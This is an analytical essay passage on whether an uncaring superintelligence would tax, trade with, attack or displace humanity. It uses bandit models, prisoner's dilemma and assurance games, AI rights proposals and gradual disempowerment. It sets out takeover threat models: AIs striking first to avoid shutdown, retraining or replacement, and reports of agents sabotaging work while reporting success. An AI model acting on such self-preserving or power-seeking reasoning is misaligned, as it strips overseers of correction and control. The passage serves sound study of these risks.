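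The American frontier is a rough test of this idea. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) argued that settlers and Native Americans negotiated when fighting demanded a lot of them and fought when it demanded less. According to the summary of their figures in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the federal government's standing army, which fought for land that settlers had previously had to fight for themselves or with the help of local militias.

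Other things changed besides the army. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that the Plains tribes' land was harder to buy because they moved with the bison and had less clearly defined rights to land than the farming tribes of the East. Congress also ended treaty-making by law in 1871, so treaties disappeared partly because the law changed.

Many of the earlier sales were hardly free exchanges either. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the price it paid for land. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) argues that colonisers used coercion before the sales to undermine consent. The stronger side could pay less because it could also attack, and it bought less often as attacking became cheaper. It also wanted land, which it could use without the people who lived there.

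### Sanctions and rival machines

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, has worked out when a superintelligence that doesn't care about people would still hold back. His 2025 paper *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, revised in June 2026 (Thompson, 2026), analyses four situations, each leaving people with less power than the last. In all four, a machine that makes paperclips needs zinc, which people own.

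People can still punish theft. They might fine the machine, limit its electricity and computing power, cut it off from the internet or keep a deposit it has paid. They will do so only if the punishment costs them less than the theft. If a theft costs people 80 and punishing it costs 60, they will punish it, and a machine that expects this will buy the zinc. If punishing it costs 90, they will let the theft go, and the machine will steal. Legal rights might strengthen this deterrent by giving AI systems more to lose.

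Thompson assumes that people notice the theft. A punishment that would deter open theft does little when the theft goes undetected, and in some experiments on present AI systems, agents sabotaged work and reported success.

Next, Thompson supposes that the machine is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. People can threaten to move part of their production to a rival that takes less. To prevent this, the machine takes only some of the zinc each year. The machine and its rivals then compete for people by robbing them less, which Thompson calls a "market for theft".

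This protection covers only what people can carry with them. Miners can take their skills and some equipment to a rival, but not the zinc deposit. The rivals could also collude, or all prefer land without people. And if the machine gives little weight to the future, it takes everything in the first year and people reach the rival with nothing. Moving still leaves them better off than staying, but it does not prevent the theft.

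### A ruler with a lasting stake

For the case of a single machine that people can neither punish nor leave, Thompson relies on an idea from the American economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang to the bandit White Wolf, though both robbed them. White Wolf took what he could and moved on, so people had little reason to produce anything he might steal. Feng stayed, took part of their income as tax and suppressed other bandits. Olson calls White Wolf a roving bandit and Feng a stationary one. He compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, not to a wolf that preys on elk.

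Suppose people produce 100 units when untaxed, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A 50 percent tax brings in 25 units, while a 90 percent tax brings in only 9. Even a purely selfish ruler who plans to stay will therefore leave people a good part of what they make.

Thompson's machine makes the same choice between taxing people and taking everything. Three quantities decide it:

- S is what the machine gains now by taking everything.
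- T is what it gains each year from a tax that leaves people willing and able to produce.
- s is what it gets in each later year if it has taken everything.

Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and that T is greater than s, because people who have lost everything produce very little. Let δ be the machine's yearly discount factor. Taxing people forever is then worth:

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

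Taking everything is worth:

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good if T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the machine taxes people if its discount factor is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At 0.8, taxing is worth 150 and taking everything 120. At 0.7, taxing is worth 100 and taking everything about 112.

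Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software has no natural lifespan. But patience also depends on how long the machine expects to stay in power. Olson observed that a king with no heir and an uncertain hold on the throne has reason to seize any asset that is worth more now than the tax it will yield during his reign. A machine that thought it had a 30 percent chance each year of losing control would have an effective discount factor of at most 0.7, even if it cared equally about every year. Developers now replace AI systems so often that a system with goals of its own could easily be in that position.

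Fast growth would have the same effect. If a machine could double its stock of useful equipment every year, a unit of zinc this year would be worth two next year. Its effective discount factor would be 0.5, and it would take everything. It might become patient enough to tax people once its growth slowed, but by then it would already have robbed some of them.

Thompson warns that building AI systems to care only about the near future could therefore backfire. Such a system would have less reason to spend decades working towards power, but if it already had power, it would also have less reason to leave people anything.

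Tyler Cowen, another economist, objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Olson's theory treats a stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser. He names Stalin and Mao as real stationary bandits. Both ruled for decades and presided over famines that killed millions of the people they taxed. A paperclip machine might fit Olson's theory better than they did, since it would have no ideology to impose or personal enemies to fear, but a machine with messier goals might not.

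A ruler can also gain by limiting itself. Thompson suggests that a machine might promise a fixed tax rate, because people would then invest more and the machine would collect more tax. Olson is pessimistic about such promises because no court can make an absolute ruler keep them. People might trust a machine more than a king if they could inspect its software and see that it would keep its promises, but they would have to know that the software they inspected was the software in charge.

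### If the machine can use the land better

Everything so far depends on T being greater than s, meaning that people who keep producing are worth more to the machine than their land and mines are without them. Thompson justifies this by noting that robbed people produce less zinc. He does not consider what happens if the machine replaces them and mines the zinc itself. The following check, which is not his, keeps S at 100 and T at 30 and changes only s.

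| Yearly yield after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing to win |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.875 |
| 29 | 0.986 |
| 40 | 1.17, which is impossible |

Once s is greater than T, taking everything yields more than taxing in the first year and in every later year. Under the formula, taxing could win only with a discount factor above 1, which no machine has. Greater patience now makes things worse for people, because it increases the advantage of taking everything. With s at 40, that advantage is 160 units at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,060 at 0.99.

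Replacing people would take time. Suppose the mines yield only 5 units a year for the first ten years after the machine takes them, and 40 a year from then on. If the machine had to make one permanent choice, it would tax people if its discount factor were between about 0.75 and 0.95. A less patient machine would want the 100 units now, and a more patient one would accept ten bad years for the better yield afterwards. But the choice would not have to be permanent, so the machine could tax people while it built their replacements, then take the mines once the replacements were ready.

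Resistance would not change this for long. Suppose people could do so much damage that taking everything brought in only 20 units in the first year, less than the tax. If s were still 40, any machine with a discount factor above 0.5 would fight anyway, because gains in later years would make up for the first-year shortfall.

Whether s would exceed T depends partly on how much people need to live and work, because a tax can take only what they produce beyond that. If a miner produces 12 units a year and needs 10, the machine can collect at most 2. If a robot produces the same 12 and needs 1 to run, the machine gets 11.

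Thompson answers this kind of comparison in a footnote. Even if the machine were better than people at mining, it might leave the work to them because its processing power was more valuable in interstellar engineering. This is comparative advantage again, and as with Smith's doctor, it requires machine labour to be scarcer than land and energy. That could well be true in the first years after people built a superintelligence. It would stop being true once the machine needed few resources to build simple robots, because they could mine zinc without using much of its processing power.

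A machine could still gain more by taxing people than by seizing their resources if people made something it valued and could not produce for itself. Zinc is a poor candidate, and so is most of what people now sell. Knowledge that depended on people living freely might be a better one, but only if the machine wanted it.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is a machine that gets only one chance to take from people. It has no reason to protect next year's tax, so it seems certain to take everything. Thompson takes his solution from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2004), a study of late 19th-century trade in what are now Angola, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to collect ivory, beeswax and rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns and could often gain more by robbing a village than by buying from it.

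The villagers kept very little in stock. They left the rubber in the forest and the tusks on the elephants until a trader had paid, and then took months or years to deliver. A caravan that attacked found almost nothing to steal, and once it had paid, it needed the villagers alive to deliver the goods. Credit therefore protected the borrowers from robbery, though lenders usually worry that it will let borrowers cheat them. By the end of the century, Angola was exporting nearly $4 million of goods from the interior every year.

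In Thompson's version, people produce only enough to live on unless the machine pays first. Suppose a completed trade is worth 10 to the machine, and using its time elsewhere is worth 8. The machine doesn't receive the zinc until the next period, so it pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 0.8. Otherwise it ignores people, because they have too little to be worth robbing. A successful credit deal gives people the full price, which is more than they keep under a tax, although Thompson describes his cases as getting steadily worse for them.

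But people can't withhold things that already exist. Leeson notes that villagers could leave goods such as ivory and wax uncollected, but could not keep people out of slave traders' reach in the same way. One caravan that set out with about 700 people gathered more than 1,500 slaves, mostly by force. Land, ore and sunlight also exist whether or not anyone works, so credit protects people only if the machine wants something that requires their future effort.

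Thompson also considers a machine that wants nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. If filters cost the machine 10 and the pollution costs people 100, both sides gain if people pay the machine any amount between 10 and 100 to install the filters. But people would need to pay with something the machine could not take, and a machine paid to pollute less would have a reason to threaten to pollute more.

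### Three conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that people would suffer the worst outcome only if they could not impose credible sanctions, they had nowhere to flee, and the machine was short-sighted. He argues that the common story that a powerful machine with the wrong goals inevitably means doom is therefore incomplete.

He is right that power and bad goals are not enough. But the three conditions are not independent, because a machine far stronger than all its rivals would both escape punishment and leave people nowhere to go. The machine also need not be short-sighted if it can use people's resources better than they can. A patient machine would then also take those resources, though it might wait until it was ready. Premise 5 is most likely to be false in the early years, when machines still need human labour and people can still impose sanctions. It becomes more likely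 to be true as machines learn to do without people.

### Would being taxed or enslaved count as survival?

If Thompson's machine chose to tax people, humanity would survive, and people would go on raising children and keeping some of what they made. Olson points out that from soon after settled farming began until about the time of the French Revolution, the great majority of people lived under autocrats who taxed them, and that civilization advanced anyway.

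It would still be the kind of loss Carlsmith's argument describes, in which humanity permanently loses its power without necessarily dying. Human autocrats grow old, quarrel over the succession and depend on soldiers who may change sides. Olson thinks democracy tends to emerge when no leader is strong enough to defeat the others. People ruled by a single machine could not count on any of this, so they might never be able to renegotiate the tax. The machine would also have no financial reason to support anyone who consumed more than they produced, such as the old and the very ill.

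Thompson extends his argument to slavery. He expects a patient machine to feed, educate and care for the people it owned whenever that raised their output over time, and to avoid pointless cruelty. But planters' self-interest did not protect enslaved people in the Caribbean sugar colonies, where it was profitable to work them to death and buy replacements. Deaths among enslaved people there exceeded births for generations.

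The argument for displacement would still hold if people survived as slaves, because they would have lost all control over their future and their owner would decide how many of them to keep. They would also survive only as long as they were worth keeping. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to take slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to justify guarding him. A machine with cheap robots could likewise have little or no reason to keep people.

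## Would each side attack out of fear of the other?

A machine that needed nothing people own might still attack them to stop them from switching it off, retraining it or building a competitor. People might attack a machine they could have lived with because they expect it to attack first, and more energy or land would not remove either fear.

A binding promise of peace might keep each side from attacking out of fear, but the two sides may be unable to make one. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement, but at least one would later gain by breaking it, and nobody could force it to keep its word.

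### A prisoner's dilemma

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) treats the conflict as a game between two players, people and AI. Salib is the law professor who argued that an AI might fear its own successor, and Goldstein is a philosopher. Each player can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it, and for the AI it includes anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

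| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI doesn't attack, people get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI does attack, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. People therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

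Only the order of the numbers matters, and it depends on two main assumptions. The first is that attacking is easier than defending. If defences were good enough to reduce the value of a lone attack from 5,000 to 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. The second is that victory is permanent, so the winner gets everything that survives the war. Salib and Goldstein argue that a limited attack would make little sense, since an AI that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group.

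The model also assumes that AI systems remain company property, as they are under current law. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. If the AI resisted, the police and the government would take the company's side, so the AI would have reason to treat people in general as its opponents. Everyone would then share the risk of retaliation, though only the company would benefit from the replacement.

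It makes sense to count ordinary retraining as an attack only if the AI cares a great deal about keeping its goals. Some current models resist replacement in staged tests, but many comply. An AI that didn't mind retraining would have much less to fear from people.

### Why threats and promises fail

The threat of punishment does little to deter an AI that already expects people to switch it off. A contract in which each side promises not to attack would also fail, because the losing side could not enforce it. People could not sue an AI that had broken the contract and won, since no court would remain and perhaps no people either, and an AI could not sue after people had deleted it.

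Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted, while leaving people free to make them work. Suppose people would get 5,000 by attacking, and this right shifts 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. People get 3,500 by exploiting it, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

This works only within a narrow range. The AI must receive more than 1,000, or it will fight, and less than 2,000, or people will have no reason to exploit it. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would have to receive more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. People also lose exactly as much from the right as the AI gains, so the AI has reason to suspect that they will eventually take the right away.

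### Peace through small trades

Salib and Goldstein's preferred remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. A court can enforce a bargain of this size, so neither side has to trust the other with its survival. The AI needs property rights because contracts would be worthless to it if its owner could confiscate the proceeds. It needs the right to sue because an offer from someone who is free to destroy it is close to a threat.

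In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until one of them attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a lone attack. Peace is then the most profitable choice, provided the other side also keeps the peace.

The calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would only increase the number of trades needed. But for a sufficiently impatient player, no number would be enough. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, trading forever is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. This requires a yearly discount factor above about 0.80 if the parties trade daily, and above 0.9994 if they trade once a year. Frequent trades therefore do more to preserve peace than occasional trades of the same size.

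Another assumption that favours peace is that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 however long it has already traded, as if victory wiped out its earlier earnings. A real attacker would presumably keep them, so past trades would give it no reason to hold back. Even after 1,667 trades, it would hold back only if it expected at least another 1,667. Peace would then last only while each side expected the other to remain useful. Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy fails if human labour becomes worthless to AIs, though they think comparative advantage could prevent this for a long time.

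They also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent towards each other. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies linking it with conflict. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and all these cases involve only humans.

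### How much suspicion is enough?

War is still possible when peace becomes more profitable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. The higher payoff from peace turns the prisoner's dilemma into what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice.

The more trade is worth, the more suspicion it takes to start a war. If all future trade is worth 5,001 to a side, it should attack if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is above about 0.1 percent. At 6,000 the threshold is 50 percent, and at 10,000 it is 83 percent. Trade that is barely better than conquest therefore does almost nothing to prevent an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them, because people would be giving something up, which is more convincing than a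 promise.

If war would be worse for both sides than surrender, the game is chicken. The table compares the three games from the AI's point of view, and people face a similar choice in each.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 | 500 | −1,000 |
| Only the AI attacks | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Only people attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
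| Best reply to an attack | Attack | Attack | Give way |
| Best reply to peace | Attack | Keep the peace | Attack |

Fear leads to war in an assurance game but prevents it in chicken, where a side that is sure the other will attack does better to give way. But in chicken, each side also tries to convince the other that it cannot back down. If both commit themselves before learning what the other has done, they end up in a war that neither wanted.

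The assurance figures come from *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum that reworks Salib and Goldstein's model. They apply to an AI that relies heavily on people to run power stations and maintain data centres, so defeating them would cost it much of what it needs. If the AI depends on people only moderately, the post gives it 4,000 for attacking when people don't and 3,500 for peace. The AI then attacks regardless of what people do, and people have to fight even though they would have preferred peace.

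The post also considers a version of the game in which the AI faces the company that built it instead of humanity. While the AI still needs the company's computers and staff, it gets 1,500 by attacking alone and 4,000 by cooperating. Once it can maintain itself, it gets 5,000 by attacking alone, and peace breaks down. These numbers are invented, like the original ones, so they only illustrate how the AI's dependence on the company could change the game.

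### More than two players

Real conflicts would probably involve many AIs and many human groups. Salib and Goldstein defend their two-player version by arguing that millions of copies of one AI with identical goals could act together, and that the first AI of this kind might draw investment away from others. If they are wrong, the effect of adding AIs depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If ten AIs each had an independent 5 percent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacked would be about 40 percent, which would be disastrous if a single attacker could win. If defence is easier, the other nine could make people safer by helping to stop the attacker, and they would have a reason to help because a war would disrupt their trade too.

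Divisions among humans make it harder to reassure an AI. One country could grant AIs rights while another kept deleting them, and a company under pressure from competitors might ignore a policy that suited humanity as a whole. Humans might also fight each other over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that states could start a pre-emptive war before a rival builds superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. Such a war could kill many people even if no AI chose to attack.

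### Uncertain and shifting strength

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides want. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. On average, each side would get 40 percent of the resources by fighting, so both would do better by splitting them evenly.

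One of Fearon's answers is that states misjudge each other's strength. If both sides in the example think they have a 65 percent chance of winning, each expects 52 percent from a war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks such mistakes are especially likely between people and AI because AI systems are hard to interpret, their capabilities are hard to measure, and people and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same information. Partly for this reason, he and Salib would not give AIs a general right to privacy.

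Fearon's other answer is commitment problems, which get worse when the balance of power is changing. Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 percent chance next year. Under the same assumptions, fighting now is worth 64 percent of all resources to them, and fighting next year is worth 16 percent. The AI could offer them 70 percent forever, but next year it could expect 64 percent from a war, compared with 30 percent under the deal, so it would have a strong reason to break its promise. People who foresaw this might attack immediately.

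The same problem can give an AI a reason to strike first. If it learns that its developer will soon finish a stronger and better-behaved replacement, its chances of winning will never be better than they are now. *From Conflict to Coexistence* suggests that an AI might rewrite its own code so that it could not attack, and then prove to people that it had done so. The proof would also have to cover any successors the AI might build.

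### AIs that are sure to win

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, roughly human-level systems with a wide margin on either side. People can switch off weaker ones. An AI that is certain to win with almost no losses has nothing to fear from people, so giving it rights would not restrain it. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are this strong, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Their model therefore applies better to the years before superintelligence than to a superintelligence that could easily defeat everyone.

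The change between the two would probably be gradual. An AI with a 99 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed 1 percent of all resources could expect to end up with about 98 percent of them by fighting. It would still do better to accept a deal that left people with 1.5 percent. That might well be enough for people to live on, but they would need some way to hold the AI to the deal as it grew stronger.

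### Would rights give AIs power sooner?

The obvious objection to the remedy is that an AI with property could buy computers, weapons and political influence until it no longer needed peace. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes a related worry from a Guardian interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called demands for AI rights a huge mistake because rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down".

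Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference for AIs that people can easily control or that are sure to win. For AIs in between, they consider conflict practically certain without rights, so granting rights can only prevent or delay it. The danger is that an AI uses the delay to become unbeatable. To stop this, they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and would not grant them a right to copy themselves. Fines would deter an AI with rights because it would have something to lose. People could also prepare a system to cripple advanced chip production after an attack, which would hurt AIs more than people.

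This reply depends on the claim that conflict is otherwise nearly certain, which follows from the payoffs they chose. If AIs would have kept the peace anyway, giving them rights would increase their power without making anyone safer. A delay also helps whichever side is gaining strength faster, which is likely to be the AIs.

They regard granting AIs rights early as low-risk, partly because people would probably override those rights after a frightening incident. But an AI that knew this would have less reason to rely on its rights, especially if it could lose them because a different AI had attacked someone.

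### The evolutionary case for avoiding conflict

Evolution offers a more hopeful comparison. Species with conflicting interests cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other far more often than they fight until one is extinct. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young ones alone, probably because the monkeys help them find rodents. Jellyfish sting swimmers, but swimming somewhere else is much easier than exterminating jellyfish.

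The biologist John Maynard Smith explained this kind of restraint with the hawk–dove game, a version of chicken. Hawks fight over food until one of them is injured, while doves retreat from a hawk and share with each other. If the food has value V and an injury does a greater harm, C, the share of hawks in the population settles at V/C. With V at 20 and C at 100, a fifth are hawks, because any more would injure each other too often for fighting to be worthwhile.

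By the same logic, a misaligned AI would avoid people or cooperate with them whenever that was easier than going to war. Greater intelligence would not necessarily make it more aggressive, because it would make people easier to avoid as well as easier to defeat.

But an AI much stronger than people would run little risk of injury. If C fell to 10 while V stayed at 20, everyone in the population would do best as a hawk. Animals also fight over one meal or mate at a time, whereas in Salib and Goldstein's model a single victory ends the contest forever. And people lose little by leaving jellyfish alone, because jellyfish can't shut them down or build a rival to them, as people could do to an AI.

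Counting peaceful relationships between species also overstates the chance of peace, because the count includes many species that people hardly ever meet. People in Britain wiped out wolves, which killed their livestock. The evolutionary case for peace is strongest for an AI that would suffer badly in a war and that people could not easily switch off, because neither side would then gain much by striking first.

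## Displacement without an attack

People could go hungry or lose control even if machines never attacked them. Prices could rise until people cannot afford to live, companies and governments could stop needing people, or people could choose to leave the world to machines they regard as their heirs. In these cases, the argument does not need premise 5, that displacing people serves machines better than trading with them, or premise 6, that machines could overcome resistance.

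### Priced out of energy and land

Joy quotes the argument about prices from *Robot*, a 1998 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec imagines robot industries competing with one another for matter, energy and space, and bidding prices up "beyond human reach". He supports this with the example of the mammals that crossed into South America. Their history turned out to be more complicated than he thought, but the economic argument does not depend on it.

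A hypothetical town has a power station that sells 100 units of energy a year. The townspeople need 20 units to stay alive. At first they spend a total of $1,000 a year on energy, and so do the machine-run firms. The price of a unit is total spending divided by 100. The townspeople's spending then grows by 3 percent a year and the firms' by 20 percent.

| Year | People spend | Firms spend | Price per unit | Cost of the 20 units people need | Units people can buy |
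|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $20 | $400 | 50 |
| 5 | $1,159 | $2,488 | $36 | $730 | 32 |
| 10 | $1,344 | $6,192 | $75 | $1,507 | 18 |

After ten years people have a third more money to spend on energy, but its price has nearly quadrupled, so they can no longer buy enough to live. Because the supply is fixed, the amount they can buy depends on their share of total spending on energy, which has fallen from 50 to 18 percent. They would still be short of energy even if clothes and films had become almost free.

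This route depends on the part of premise 4 about competing for the same resources. It also requires buyers who won't hold back for people's sake, which is a mild form of premise 3. The firms don't have to be superintelligent (premise 1) or design their successors (premise 2). An obedient machine bidding on behalf of a human owner would raise the price just as much.

For this to happen, though, the machines have to be buyers. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected the prices of basic goods to plummet, because efficient robots would produce a great deal and consume nothing frivolous. People without jobs still couldn't pay, so in the extreme case robots would fill warehouses with food that nobody could buy. That problem is much easier to solve, because the robots could give away food they had no use for. It becomes hard once machines have their own uses for the land and energy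 that people live on. According to Darden Ideas to Action's *The rise of artificially intelligent agents*, the economist Anton Korinek thinks an economy "by the machines and for the machines" is possible and would not need people to function.

### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual precedent for workers whose labour is no longer worth the cost of keeping them. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives a count of the animals left on American farms.

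| Year | Horses and mules | Average yearly decline since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 3 percent |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 6 percent |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 10 percent |

Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Horse numbers fell faster as tractors became more versatile. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. Mules lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms, where labour was cheap and farmers could not afford tractors.

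Farm work for horses and mules declined before the animals themselves disappeared. In 1956, about a third of farms still used them in the fields, but two-thirds of those farms did so for fewer than ten days a year. Between 1948 and 1958, the number of animals slaughtered, mostly for dog and cat food, was equal to about 40 percent of the number that disappeared from farms.

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage "did not pay for their feed". The horses were displaced even though their labour still had some value.

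Like the mountain gorillas, horses have since partly recovered in number because people wanted them around. The American Horse Council estimated that the United States had more than 6 million horses in 2023, kept mostly for riding, racing and showing.

### Owning, voting and taxing

In reply to Clark's comparison of workers to horses, Reason, an American magazine, argues that displaced workers can act to shape their own future, and need not "fear the glue factory" even if a small elite owns all the robots. Unlike horses, people can own the farm, buy the tractor and live on the harvest. They can also vote for governments that tax those who own more.

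Moravec gave much the same reply to his own argument. He wrote that nobody lives in a completely free market, and that governments could use taxes to support people "in high style" on what robots produce, perhaps for a long while. The example of the town with the power station shows why the tax need not be ruinous. In year 10, moving 2.6 percent of the firms' energy spending to the townspeople would let them buy their 20 units again. The rate would have to be about 16 percent in year 20, but it would never have to exceed 20 percent however rich the firms became, because the townspeople need only 20 of the 100 units. If the townspeople owned the station, they would need no tax, because they could keep 20 units and sell the rest, and they would grow richer as the price rose.

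Economists broadly agree that such transfers are possible. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, find that under plausible conditions a government could compensate those who lose out, using taxes that do not distort the economy, even if machines come to dominate human labour. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that rich countries already have suitable systems, such as state pensions and disability allowances. Moravec proposed gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He also described a 1980s plan by James Albus, an automation specialist in the American government, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries.

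The harder problem is keeping such a system going. Property protects only people who have some, and the poorest half of the world's population owns about 2 percent of its wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. Moravec expected robot companies to leave places that taxed too heavily, and others to move their research into space, where the parent firm might go bankrupt and leave its machines with no owner, taxes or voters to answer to. The machines would redesign themselves as they liked, and the laws their makers had built into them would fade. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview with him for Wired, Moravec suggested that law-abiding companies could police the rogue ones. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first set, and that the arrangement seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said that everything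 would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws.

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about law. In *Prefer law to values*, he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't much mind what the locals value, but needs them to respect property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a long time if very capable robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people.

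This requires the robots to have a reason to leave the retirees' property alone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong essay, proposes one that doesn't depend on kindness. Law works when a large majority is committed to punishing anyone who robs a minority. A robot that wanted to rob people would have to recruit most of the other robots before any of them reported it. The others would also have to worry about the precedent, since some of them could become the next minority once the people were gone. Guive's *The case for AI property rights* similarly argues for letting AIs own property, because they would then rely on the same rules as people.

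The LessWrong essay also argues that this protection would fail if there were an obvious line between people and machines. The machines could then all expect one another to side against people, and could rob them without seeming to threaten anyone else. It would therefore be a bad idea to put the two groups under different laws, but Moravec proposes doing so. His robots can't vote, carry special laws in their software and pay for everyone's pension. It is not clear how far a government could tax machines to protect people who own nothing, while keeping machines and people under the same laws to protect those who own something. A tax on all large fortunes, whether held by people or machines, would draw a less obvious line than a tax on robots.

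### When institutions stop needing people

Pensions and property rights need a government to keep enforcing them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people's hold over governments, economies and cultures rests on these systems' need for people, which AI could remove. People steer the systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but the systems also serve people because they can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen it absent.

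Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. In the United States, consumers account for around 70 percent of spending, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent of national income for over a century. States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Even ideas need people to spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out.

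This dependence could fade without anyone planning it:

1. A company that has people approve every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide.
2. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to do, so employers have even more reason to automate it.
3. The government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, and has less to lose if its citizens are badly educated or unhappy.
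4. AI takes over police and military work, so a government no longer has to worry that its own forces will disobey.

Each step benefits whoever takes it. Companies that profit from one step can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes the next step easier. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome relative disempowerment if people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer meet basic needs.

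This argument does not require superintelligence, self-designed successors or disobedient machines, so it does not need premises 1, 2, 3, 5 or 6. Every AI system could follow its instructions, and institutions pursuing profit, security or an audience could still, in combination, give people too little weight. The argument does need a weaker version of premise 4, because people lose basic necessities only if those institutions come to have other uses for the resources.

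Taxing machines might also not be enough, by this argument. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly willing to pay. If the state instead distributes income from AI to people who have no other income, it gains power over them and needs nothing from them in return. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can ignore much of what their citizens want.

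Moravec had used some of the same countries as an encouraging example. He praised Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for spreading oil wealth widely through free health care and undemanding government jobs, while foreign workers did the work he imagined robots doing. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Saudi citizens receive a great deal from a state whose legislature they do not elect. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil in the late 1960s, and it has remained one while growing rich from oil. This suggests that the order of events matters, and that countries should strengthen people's control over their governments before AI provides most of their revenue. But the Norwegian state still relies on its citizens for labor, taxes and soldiers, so its example does not show what would happen if a state needed none of these.

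### Would people let it happen?

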